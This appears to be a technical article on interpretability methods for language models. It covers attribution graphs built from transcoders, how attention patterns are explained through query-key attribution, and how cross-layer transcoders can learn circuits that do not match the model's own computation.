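The residual stream contributes +0.6 and the head contributes −0.6, so the two routes cancel and the graph has no edge. If only a quarter of the head's attention went to this position, the edge would be 0.3. A missing edge means that the routes sum to zero under this prompt's attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that summing the routes discards useful structure, such as which head carried the content.

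Edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, and the reason follows from what the feature reads. The residual stream at *t* is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and error terms, each carried there by fixed matrices. The pre-activation $h_t$ is the dot product of this sum with $e_t$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

where *s* now includes embeddings and error nodes. For these, the edge formula uses the vector itself in place of $z_s d_{s,\ell}$. The split is exact because the attention weights and divisors are fixed.

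Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives edges of +3, +2 and −1.5 from other features and +0.5 from an error node. Its pre-activation and activation are both 4. Removing the source of the first edge would lower the pre-activation to 1, and the feature would stay active. Reversing the sign of that source's activation would lower the pre-activation to −2, and the feature would switch off. The edges are exact for the run they describe, but because of the threshold, changing a source can affect the activation less than the edge's value implies.

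Edges in this graph can be negative, unlike those of rollout or information flow routes. Each edge also measures only what affects its target. A long vector perpendicular to $e_t$ gets no edge to *t*, even though it makes up a large part of the residual stream. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing back from the output stops at them.

The software computes all edges into a node with one backward pass through the original model, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and divisors as constants. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph and draw only its most influential part.

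### Reading the graph for "DAG"

The simplified diagram of the graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" activate a group labelled "say D_", features for "Analytics" activate "say _A", and features for "Group" activate "say _G". An underscore stands for any letter. The first two paths also lead to "say DA_", and all three reach "say DAG" and the output. Other features, which respond to the start of an acronym or to the N already there, also raise the logit of "dag".

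The word features are active at the positions of their words, while the "say" features are active at the final "n". Every edge between them must therefore pass through at least one attention head. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the heads bring information about each word to the final position, where the MLPs amplify it. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output. This edge represents routes that pass through attention heads but no other features.

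People label a feature by looking at texts that activate it and at the tokens it promotes. The "say DAG" feature is active before "dag" in words such as "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament, and "Mesdag", a Dutch surname. This suggests that it promotes the letters "dag" in general. Its role in an acronym comes from the features that activate it on this prompt.

Each box in the diagram is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers treat as one. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, looking for ones that promote one another and whose effects on later nodes have the same sign. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The "say D_" box contains six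 features, while "say _A" contains only one.

The interactive version of the graph lists the inputs to each feature with their weights. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1, so each can be read as a share. The table sums the shares by label for one of the "say DA_" features and for "say DAG", using the values from Ameisen and colleagues. A minus sign means that a source lowers the pre-activation, and a dash means that it is not among the listed inputs.

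| Source | Into "say DA_" | Into "say DAG" |
|---|---|---|
| "National" | – | 1.1% |
| "Digital" | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| "Analytics" | 25.1% | 8.1% |
| "Group" | −0.9% | 4.3% |
| "say D_" | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| "say _A" | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| "say _G" | – | 9.2% |
| "say DA_" | – | 10.0% |
| "n" at the start of a word | 4.5% | −15.3% |
| Error nodes | 10.4% | 8.5% |

The numbers broadly support the diagram. "Say DA_" gets its input mainly from "Digital" and "Analytics", and "say DAG" receives similar amounts from the groups for D, DA and G. But the order of the steps is less clear than in the diagram. "Digital" contributes more to "say DA_" directly than the "say D_" features do. The "say DA_" feature in the table also directly provides 4.2% of the output's listed input, almost as much as the 4.6% from "say DAG". Multiplying the shares along the route from "say DA_" through "say DAG" to the output gives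 0.2%, so the direct edge is more than 20 times as strong as that route.

The strongest single input to "say DAG" is negative and has no box in the diagram. It comes from a feature for an "n" at the start of a word, presumably because "ndag" doesn't begin any common word. The diagram also doesn't show a small conflict within the "Group" row, where one feature raises the pre-activation of "say DA_" and two others lower it.

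The third-largest input to "say DA_" is an error node from layer 12 at the final position. Together, the five error nodes in the list provide a net 10.4% of the input, or 14.4% ignoring signs. MLP output that the transcoder did not reproduce therefore helps activate this feature, and the graph cannot show which words that output came from.

"National" has almost no influence, although it is the first word of the name. Its initial is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph does not show. They did not test this explanation on the acronym. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

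### Inhibiting the groups

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded every MLP output. They then changed the recorded outputs, up to a chosen layer, as if they had flipped the sign of every feature's activation in one supernode. In a second run, they used the changed outputs up to that layer and let the model compute its MLP outputs normally above it. They kept the attention patterns from the first run.

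When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited "Group" in this way, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" rose to 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The model stopped producing the G but still used the letters D and A, as one would expect if the three words act through largely separate paths. One would not have expected "ADA" from the graph, though, because it makes the acronym "NADA", with the D in the wrong place. This probably happened because the "say DA_" feature in the table promotes "ada" more than any other token, while "dag" is only tenth. Once the features for G no longer favour "dag", the tokens higher on that list can become more probable.

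This result also shows that a feature's share of the input is a poor guide to the size of its effect. "Group" and "say _G" together provide 13.5% of the listed input to "say DAG", yet reversing the "Group" features nearly eliminated the answer. This is partly because reversing an activation changes the residual stream twice as much as removing it. Direct edges to the output and competition between tokens in the softmax can add to the effect.

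Inhibiting the features for each word also weakened the matching letter group, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely changed the logit of "dag". Ameisen and colleagues saw an effect from "say _A" only when they multiplied its activation by −5. They attribute the weak result partly to the group having only one feature and partly to it acting on the output through "say DA_". This fits the small shares in the table. But the feature's activation is normally nowhere near −5 times its usual value, so the stronger test shows that "say _A" can affect the answer, not how much it normally does.

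The tests of "Digital" and "Analytics" vary in how strong their evidence is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that some direct effects are bound to agree with the graph, because up to the chosen layer the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, fixed attention patterns and encoder vectors as the edge formula. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. For each inhibited group in the acronym test, Ameisen and colleagues used the range of layers that lowered the logit of "dag" the most, so the results show each group's largest effect.

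Another experiment on the same prompt tested whether "Analytics" acts through later features. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activation of each "Analytics" feature by −10 and varied the last layer of the intervention. The effect on "dag" was strongest when the intervention ended below the layers with the acronym features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and above. Extending the intervention into those layers held their MLP outputs at the prepared values, which kept the acronym features from responding, and the effect weakened. This is good evidence that "Analytics" works largely through features in the later layers, although it doesn't show how much passes through each of them. Broader tests on other prompts have had more mixed results.

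### From Dunefsky's circuits to open-source tools

The basic method comes from Dunefsky and colleagues, who used feature activations and fixed attention weights to trace a transcoder feature back through MLPs and attention heads. Their algorithm finds the most important inputs to a feature, then the most important inputs to each of those, and discards the rest at every step. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and a pruning rule that takes the whole graph into account.

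Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library, *circuit-tracer*, in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It computes the direct effects of features, error nodes and input tokens on one another and on the output, and it lets users change a feature's activation to test a graph. The first examples used the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The website Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

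The library needs a trained transcoder for each model, and training one can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

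## Two answers whose graphs leave out why attention went where it did

The graph for "DAG" explains much of the answer without showing why any head attended where it did. For other prompts, choosing where to attend is the main step, and a graph that omits it explains very little. Kamath and colleagues revisited two such prompts, both of which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes correctly.

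Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally". The March 2025 method draws a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the logit of "Sally". According to the graph, the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" occurs earlier in the text. "Visiting" and "sad" also occur earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead.

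The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model outputs "B". The graph links features on the letter "B" in the list of options to the logit of "B", either directly or through "say B" features. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, or how it used that to select the letter.

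### The missing term

At position *i*, a head adds the vector $a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$ for each source position *j*. If something earlier in the model changes slightly, this vector changes by about

$$a_{ij}\,\Delta x_j\,W_{OV} \;+\; \Delta a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

The left-hand term is a change in the content the head carries, and the right-hand term is a change in how much attention the head gives that content. An attribution graph treats $a_{ij}$ as a constant, so the right-hand term is zero and has no edge.

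If we changed the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", the name "Sally" would still be there to copy, but the word before it would no longer match the last word of the prompt. Most of the effect on the answer would probably come through the attention weight, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

Freezing attention is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes *circuit-tracer*'s approach as keeping the model's own attention and fixing its patterns, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same step. If the attention weights could vary, the edges into a feature would no longer add up exactly.

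### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues therefore keep the edges linear and explain the attention weights separately. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer, so that the vector at a position becomes a sum of active features, a constant bias *b* and an error *ε*:

$$x_i = \sum_m z_{m,i}\,d_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_{m,i}$ is the activation of feature *m* at position *i*, and $d_m$ is its decoder vector. A head's attention score before the softmax is a product of two such vectors, one at the position that attends (the query side) and one at the position it may attend to (the key side). Multiplying out the two sums gives

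$$x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top} = \sum_m \sum_n z_{m,i}\,z_{n,j}\;d_m W_{QK}\,d_n^{\top} + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. Each term belongs to a pair of features and may raise or lower the score. If 100 features are active at each position, each side has 102 pieces, including the bias and the error, so one head has 10,404 terms for one pair of positions. The interface lists them by size. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix between query and key depend on the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to these models, but the scores then include positional information that the features do not.

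A pair of features differs from an ordinary edge because its contribution is a product. If either feature is inactive, the contribution is zero, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

The decomposition explains a score, but the head uses a weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If a head gives three positions scores of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the second score rises to 5, the first position's weight drops to 0.27, although every term in its own score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for all positions, including negative terms, but they have to search by hand for the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

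Some large terms, even the first in the list, may not affect where the head attends. Leaving normalisation and position embeddings aside, a query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, which doesn't change the softmax output. A key feature paired with the query-side bias can change it, because the key feature is active at some positions and not at others. Such a term shifts attention toward certain content, whatever the query features are.

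### Assigning edges to heads

A researcher also needs to know which heads to inspect for a given edge, but the transcoder graph doesn't record this because each edge sums all routes between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each attention block multiplies the number of routes by 13 (12 heads plus the residual connection), so two features separated by ten blocks have 13¹⁰ routes, about 138 billion. Matrix multiplication computes the sum with little compute, but separating it into routes means handling them one by one. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

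Kamath and colleagues avoid it by putting features at every layer. An edge then crosses only one attention block, and a route through two heads becomes two edges with a feature between them. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge, but with 12 heads there are at most 12 shares to compute. They call these shares head loadings. For a source feature *s* at position *j* and a target feature *t* at position *i*, the loading of head *h* is

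$$z_s\,z_t\;a^{h}_{ij}\,\big(d_s W^{h}_{OV}\,d_t^{\top}\big)$$

For example, suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the target has an activation of 3. One head attends with a weight of 0.8, and its OV matrix turns $d_s$ into a vector whose dot product with $d_t$ is 0.5, so its loading is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.4. Another head attends with a weight of 0.1 and has a dot product of −1, so its loading is 2 × 0.1 × (−1) × 3 = −0.6. Together they contribute 1.8 to the edge. The first head has the larger loading, so its QK attributions are the ones worth reading. The formula still treats each attention weight as a recorded constant.

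Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to add the extra features. One replaced attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features are carried by combinations of heads. Another trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. With both methods, errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graph. The team settled on the third method, which trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

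To account for attention, Kamath and colleagues use edges that run through the MLP as well as through attention and the residual stream. The MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so its part of the edge is a gradient, which may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Transcoders were meant to remove this difficulty. The formula also uses the target's decoder vector in place of its encoder vector, so the edges into a feature may no longer add up to its pre-activation as they did in the original graph.

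### How "Aunt" leads to "Sally"

In the new graph for the first prompt, a few heads carry "Sally" from its first occurrence to the final "Aunt". Their QK attributions combine a tendency to attend to names of any kind with a tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

The second preference works only if the vector at "Sally" already records that she is an aunt. Kamath and colleagues therefore examined the edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and almost all the strong ones go through the same few heads. These heads attend because a query-side "first name" feature interacts with a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The missing explanation therefore has two steps. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name, and later heads attend to such a name and copy it.

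To test the later step, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to compute attention scores. The heads' OV parts could still read the original vector. As the researchers turned the features down, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the features matter because they direct attention, since the name remained available to copy. The intervention covered roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, partly because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

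A variant of the prompt shows how much a diagram with one pair of features simplifies. The aunt is called Mary Sue, the text ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". The query-side "Mary" feature interacts with a key-side feature for "the token after Mary". Separately, the features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so the heads are making at least two comparisons at once. Kamath and colleagues found several more, but did not study how a head would choose the most recent of several aunts.

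Head loadings can also show a difference that is barely visible in the features. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that feed into the two answers differ somewhat, but not in a way that explains the result. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads differ too, with "concordance" heads that attend when the colour fits the fruit and "discordance" heads that attend when it does not. When the researchers steered the query side of these heads from "yellow" towards "red", the attention moved as expected and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

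### How the model finds option B

For the question about the war, a fairly small group of heads carries the edges from option B. The keys of these heads respond to a "correct answer" feature. Part of this response comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. The heads' OV circuit then copies the option's letter.

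Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" feature on the key side. They reduced it on option B's tokens, and in two further experiments they also added it to the tokens of option A or C. They report that these tests confirmed the mechanism.

This explains why the heads attended to option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 in the context of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hide the links between those positions, so the trace stops just before the step where the model connects the date to the event.

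The mechanism may not cover other questions either. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a feature marking the end of the right option cannot be the main mechanism in every case. For example, if the task is to choose the largest of three numbers, a decoder processes the first option before the other two, so it cannot mark that option as correct. The post also presents evidence that models use similar heads whether or not such a feature could work. The result for 1945 can still hold, because the model can recognise that answer as soon as it reads the date, but the post's argument and evidence count against treating the result as a general account of multiple choice.

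In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later examined one of these heads on ordinary text. The examples on which it was most active included no multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and dialogues between two speakers. In each case, its key side matched a feature for content the model had marked as relevant, and its OV part copied something stored there. The researchers tentatively conclude that the head has one general job, of which selecting answers is a special case, but they could not state that job precisely enough to test it.

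Luger and colleagues also found a clear case in which a correct list of feature pairs suggests the wrong rule. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". One early head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. That pairing fits every year in the range, but when they tried the years one after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

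Elsewhere in the same work, an attribution led to a successful prediction. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair in the attribution was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature that another head had written at the "a". The pair suggested that the head responds to a mismatch between places, which neither token alone would have suggested. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27.

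### Replacing attention layers

Some researchers look for the causes of attention without using features trained in advance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. The ACC++ method, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, identifies the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a particular token. It needs only one run of the model and no replacement layers.

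Others replace attention itself, as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with sparsely active units. The researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, including the feature pairs behind the attention scores. The model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour.

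Lorsa also has many dead parameters, which contribute nothing. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, because the outputs of real attention layers occupy only a small part of the vector space. With other settings unchanged, starting Lorsa's units inside that part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction.

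When Neuronpedia reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had reproduced Kamath and colleagues' extension on an open model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool with a similar purpose. The tool draws graphs for Qwen3-1.7B using complete replacement models, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built from Lorsa and transcoders. Attention units appear as separate nodes, each with a list of the query and key features that made it attend. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives figures for how closely these models match the original model or how much of a graph still consists of error nodes.

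The clearest measured gains come from changing the model instead. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every pair of positions in each of GPT-2's attention heads a gate that is either open or closed. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax. They then continued training the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original.

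| Measure | Original GPT-2 | Sparse GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Attention links in use | all | 0.22% |
| Heads behind 90% of the preference for the right answer in a copying task | 61 | 9 |
| Heads behind 80% of the edges from "large" to "small" | more than 40 | 5 |

The last row comes from an attribution graph for "The opposite of 'large' is". To find a head's share of an edge, Draye and colleagues removed all routes through the head and measured how much the edge changed. This avoids listing every route, but it counts a route through two heads towards both. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. The time needed for one graph fell from hours to minutes.

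In the sparse model, the key side of the five heads responds to features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues think this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a French version of the prompt in Haiku. But the extra training changed GPT-2's weights, so the simpler graph describes the retrained model. The two models have nearly equal loss, so they predict text about equally well, but they could still reach the same answer through different heads. The evidence from attribution graphs is also limited to GPT-2. Draye and colleagues made OLMo-7B's attention similarly sparse, with 0.44% of links in use, but training cross-layer transcoders for it would have taken too much compute.

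## Two transcoder graphs of one capital-city analogy

An attribution graph also depends on the kind of transcoder that supplies its features. For the 18-layer model that completed the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues trained both the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer, and a set of per-layer transcoders. Each version has 10 million features in total. They drew a graph with each version for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark".

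The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace the whole path. Both graphs describe the same run of the same model, so counting edges as steps of the computation gives two very different answers.

### Path lengths and scores

| Measure | Per-layer | Cross-layer | Linked prompt |
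|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |

Path lengths are measured from the input tokens to the output. A path's strength is the product of its normalised edge weights, so longer paths usually count for less in the average. A graph with a path of length 7 can therefore have an average path length of 3.7.

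Ameisen and colleagues list the path lengths next to links to the two capital-city graphs, but they list the scores next to links to graphs of a different prompt, whose answer is "telephone". They don't say whether any of these numbers are averages over many prompts. Each number probably describes the graph linked next to it, because a similar table on pruning gives the node count of a single graph in each row. Either way, 0.37 and 0.61 may not be the scores of the capital-city graphs. The cross-layer transcoder also had shorter paths and higher scores on average over a set of pretraining prompts, so its advantage doesn't depend on these examples.

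The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes, while the completeness score gives partial credit for each step. Errors accumulate along a path, which may explain why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are almost equal. If 78% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, a path of 3.7 steps keeps 0.78^3.7, or about 40%. With 80% and 2.3 steps, it keeps about 60%. Both results are close to the replacement scores in the table. The calculation is rough and may mix prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer graph scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. A high replacement score is therefore weak evidence that shortening the paths was correct.

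For the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder in a model this deep has about nine times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found the cross-layer transcoder better on some measures and comparable on others.

### Why the Copenhagen features repeat

In many models, the residual stream's vectors get longer from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in the 18-layer model too. They cite Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that layers make room for new content by writing it at a larger scale, so that normalisation shrinks the older content. Suppose the part of a vector that represents Copenhagen has length 3 and the whole vector has length 10. If the whole vector grows to length 30 and nothing adds to this part, its share falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Later layers would have to add another 6 to this part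 to restore its share to 0.3.

Each per-layer transcoder has to reproduce what its own MLP adds, so several may each learn a Copenhagen feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this relearning as a general property of dictionaries trained one layer at a time. A single cross-layer feature can make the additions for all of those layers.

If the later layers only maintain the content, the shorter graph loses little and is much easier to read, because nobody has to find and group the duplicates. It also reduces the risk of what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, in which one missing feature prevents them from tracing a path further back. If each of seven transcoders had an independent 10% chance of missing its Copenhagen feature, the full chain would be intact only 48% of the time.

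### Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other

Besides maintenance, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature. From then on, features for the city and the country strengthen one another in successive layers. The cross-layer graph has no edges for this interaction.

The activation of a cross-layer feature in layer 1 depends only on the input to layer 1, and the feature adds a fixed multiple of that activation in layer 10. A Denmark feature in layer 8 therefore cannot change the layer-1 feature's contribution. If the model's layer-10 MLP strengthens "Copenhagen" partly because "Denmark" is already present, the layer-1 feature can supply the strengthened amount, but the graph then attributes all of it to Copenhagen. Suppressing "Denmark" in layer 8 would weaken "Copenhagen" in layer 10 of the real model but leave the layer-1 feature's contribution unchanged.

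Ameisen and colleagues call the cross-layer graph unfaithful here only to the extent that the exchange also happens in the model. They don't report an intervention that tests this for the Copenhagen prompt, and the two kinds of transcoder did about equally well in their general perturbation tests. The cross-layer graph could therefore be missing edges for a real step in the model, or the per-layer transcoders could have introduced a step that the model doesn't take.

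### Same outputs, different mechanism

A transcoder can learn a mechanism that the model lacks even when it reproduces every output in its training data. Take an MLP with two inputs and two outputs, where $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the training inputs are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). A transcoder needs only one feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which adds 1 to both outputs when it is active. It makes no errors on the training data and uses one active feature where the MLP uses two units, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But on the input (1, 0), the MLP returns (1, 0) and the transcoder returns (0, 0).

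The difference is already visible at (1, 1) in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input:

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the MLP, each output responds only to its own input. In the transcoder, each output responds to both.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder that fails in this way. The MLP it imitates returns the absolute value of every number in its input, using two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects this input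 and outputs all three 1s, although the MLP processes it like any other input. Such features formed only when training combined a repeated input with pressure for sparsity.

A penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as very preliminary and describes two problems with this remedy. Training could adjust the transcoder's derivatives through features that have large weights but are barely active. And if a model spreads its features over shared neurons, part of its Jacobian is a by-product of that sharing, which a transcoder shouldn't copy.

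Olah's example has only one layer, so per-layer transcoders are vulnerable too. But he notes that they can diverge only so far, because each must match the model's true state after a single nonlinear step. Cross-layer features loosen this limit, since they can supply the output of a much later MLP without going through the nonlinear steps in between.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a more favourable test, on a model whose true MLP vectors are known by construction. A transcoder's learned vectors were on average 52.6% closer to the true ones, measured by cosine similarity, than a sparse autoencoder's. This supports using transcoders to study computation, but doesn't show that they recover the mechanism.

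### Two logical steps reduced to one

The paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which also exists as a post on LessWrong, tests the cross-layer case directly. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. All four inputs are either 1 or −1. The first layer computes

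$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for *c* and *d*. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so *i* is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

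A single layer can produce the same answers with a lookup table that never uses the intermediate values. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the other inputs whose answer is yes, and the four features always sum to *i*.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 inputs, and both reproduced every output. The second layer of the per-layer version read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, like the model's second layer. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer version had no active features in its second layer. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the yes cases and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph built from the cross-layer version would leave out the second step, although the model can't compute the answer without its second-layer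 neuron.

One commenter on the post asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the model give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The formulas above disagree on such inputs. For *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = *d* = 1, the model's *i* is 1, but all four features of the lookup table are 0. The post's reply was that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs, because two different multiplication procedures can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

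The sparsity penalty explains why training can favour the lookup table. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write to more layers adds very little to the penalty. Under a rule that only limits the number of active features, the extra writing isn't penalised at all. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty uses the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one, so nine vectors of length 1 count as 3, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each would count as 9 in total.

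The post proposes adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, so that nine vectors would count as 9. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The report is informal, but it suggests that this change to the penalty may not be enough.

### Evidence from open models

In the August 2025 collaboration on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, both there and on Llama 3.2 1B, but the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in a vision transformer.

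The collaboration also fine-tuned one set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between their predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A lower replacement score therefore doesn't always mean that the replacement model's predictions match the original's less closely.

The Gemma 2 2B graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" has a route through "Texas" features and shortcuts directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". If cross-layer training favours early features, the balance between these routes could depend on the transcoder as well as the model. For arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs made up of lookup-table features, although other work suggests models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations.

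The LessWrong post reports signs of the predicted shift towards early layers. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers supplied nearly all of the positive contribution to the top logit, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two transcoders. Early features would also be heavily used if the model really did compute a feature early and then maintain it.

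The pattern is milder in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features per token that could be divided freely among the layers. Layer 3 had 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer had only 0.9. Layer 16, in the middle, had the most, with 14.4. A JumpReLU transcoder also peaked in layer 16. Early features help reconstruct later layers in this model, but most of the later layers still have features of their own.

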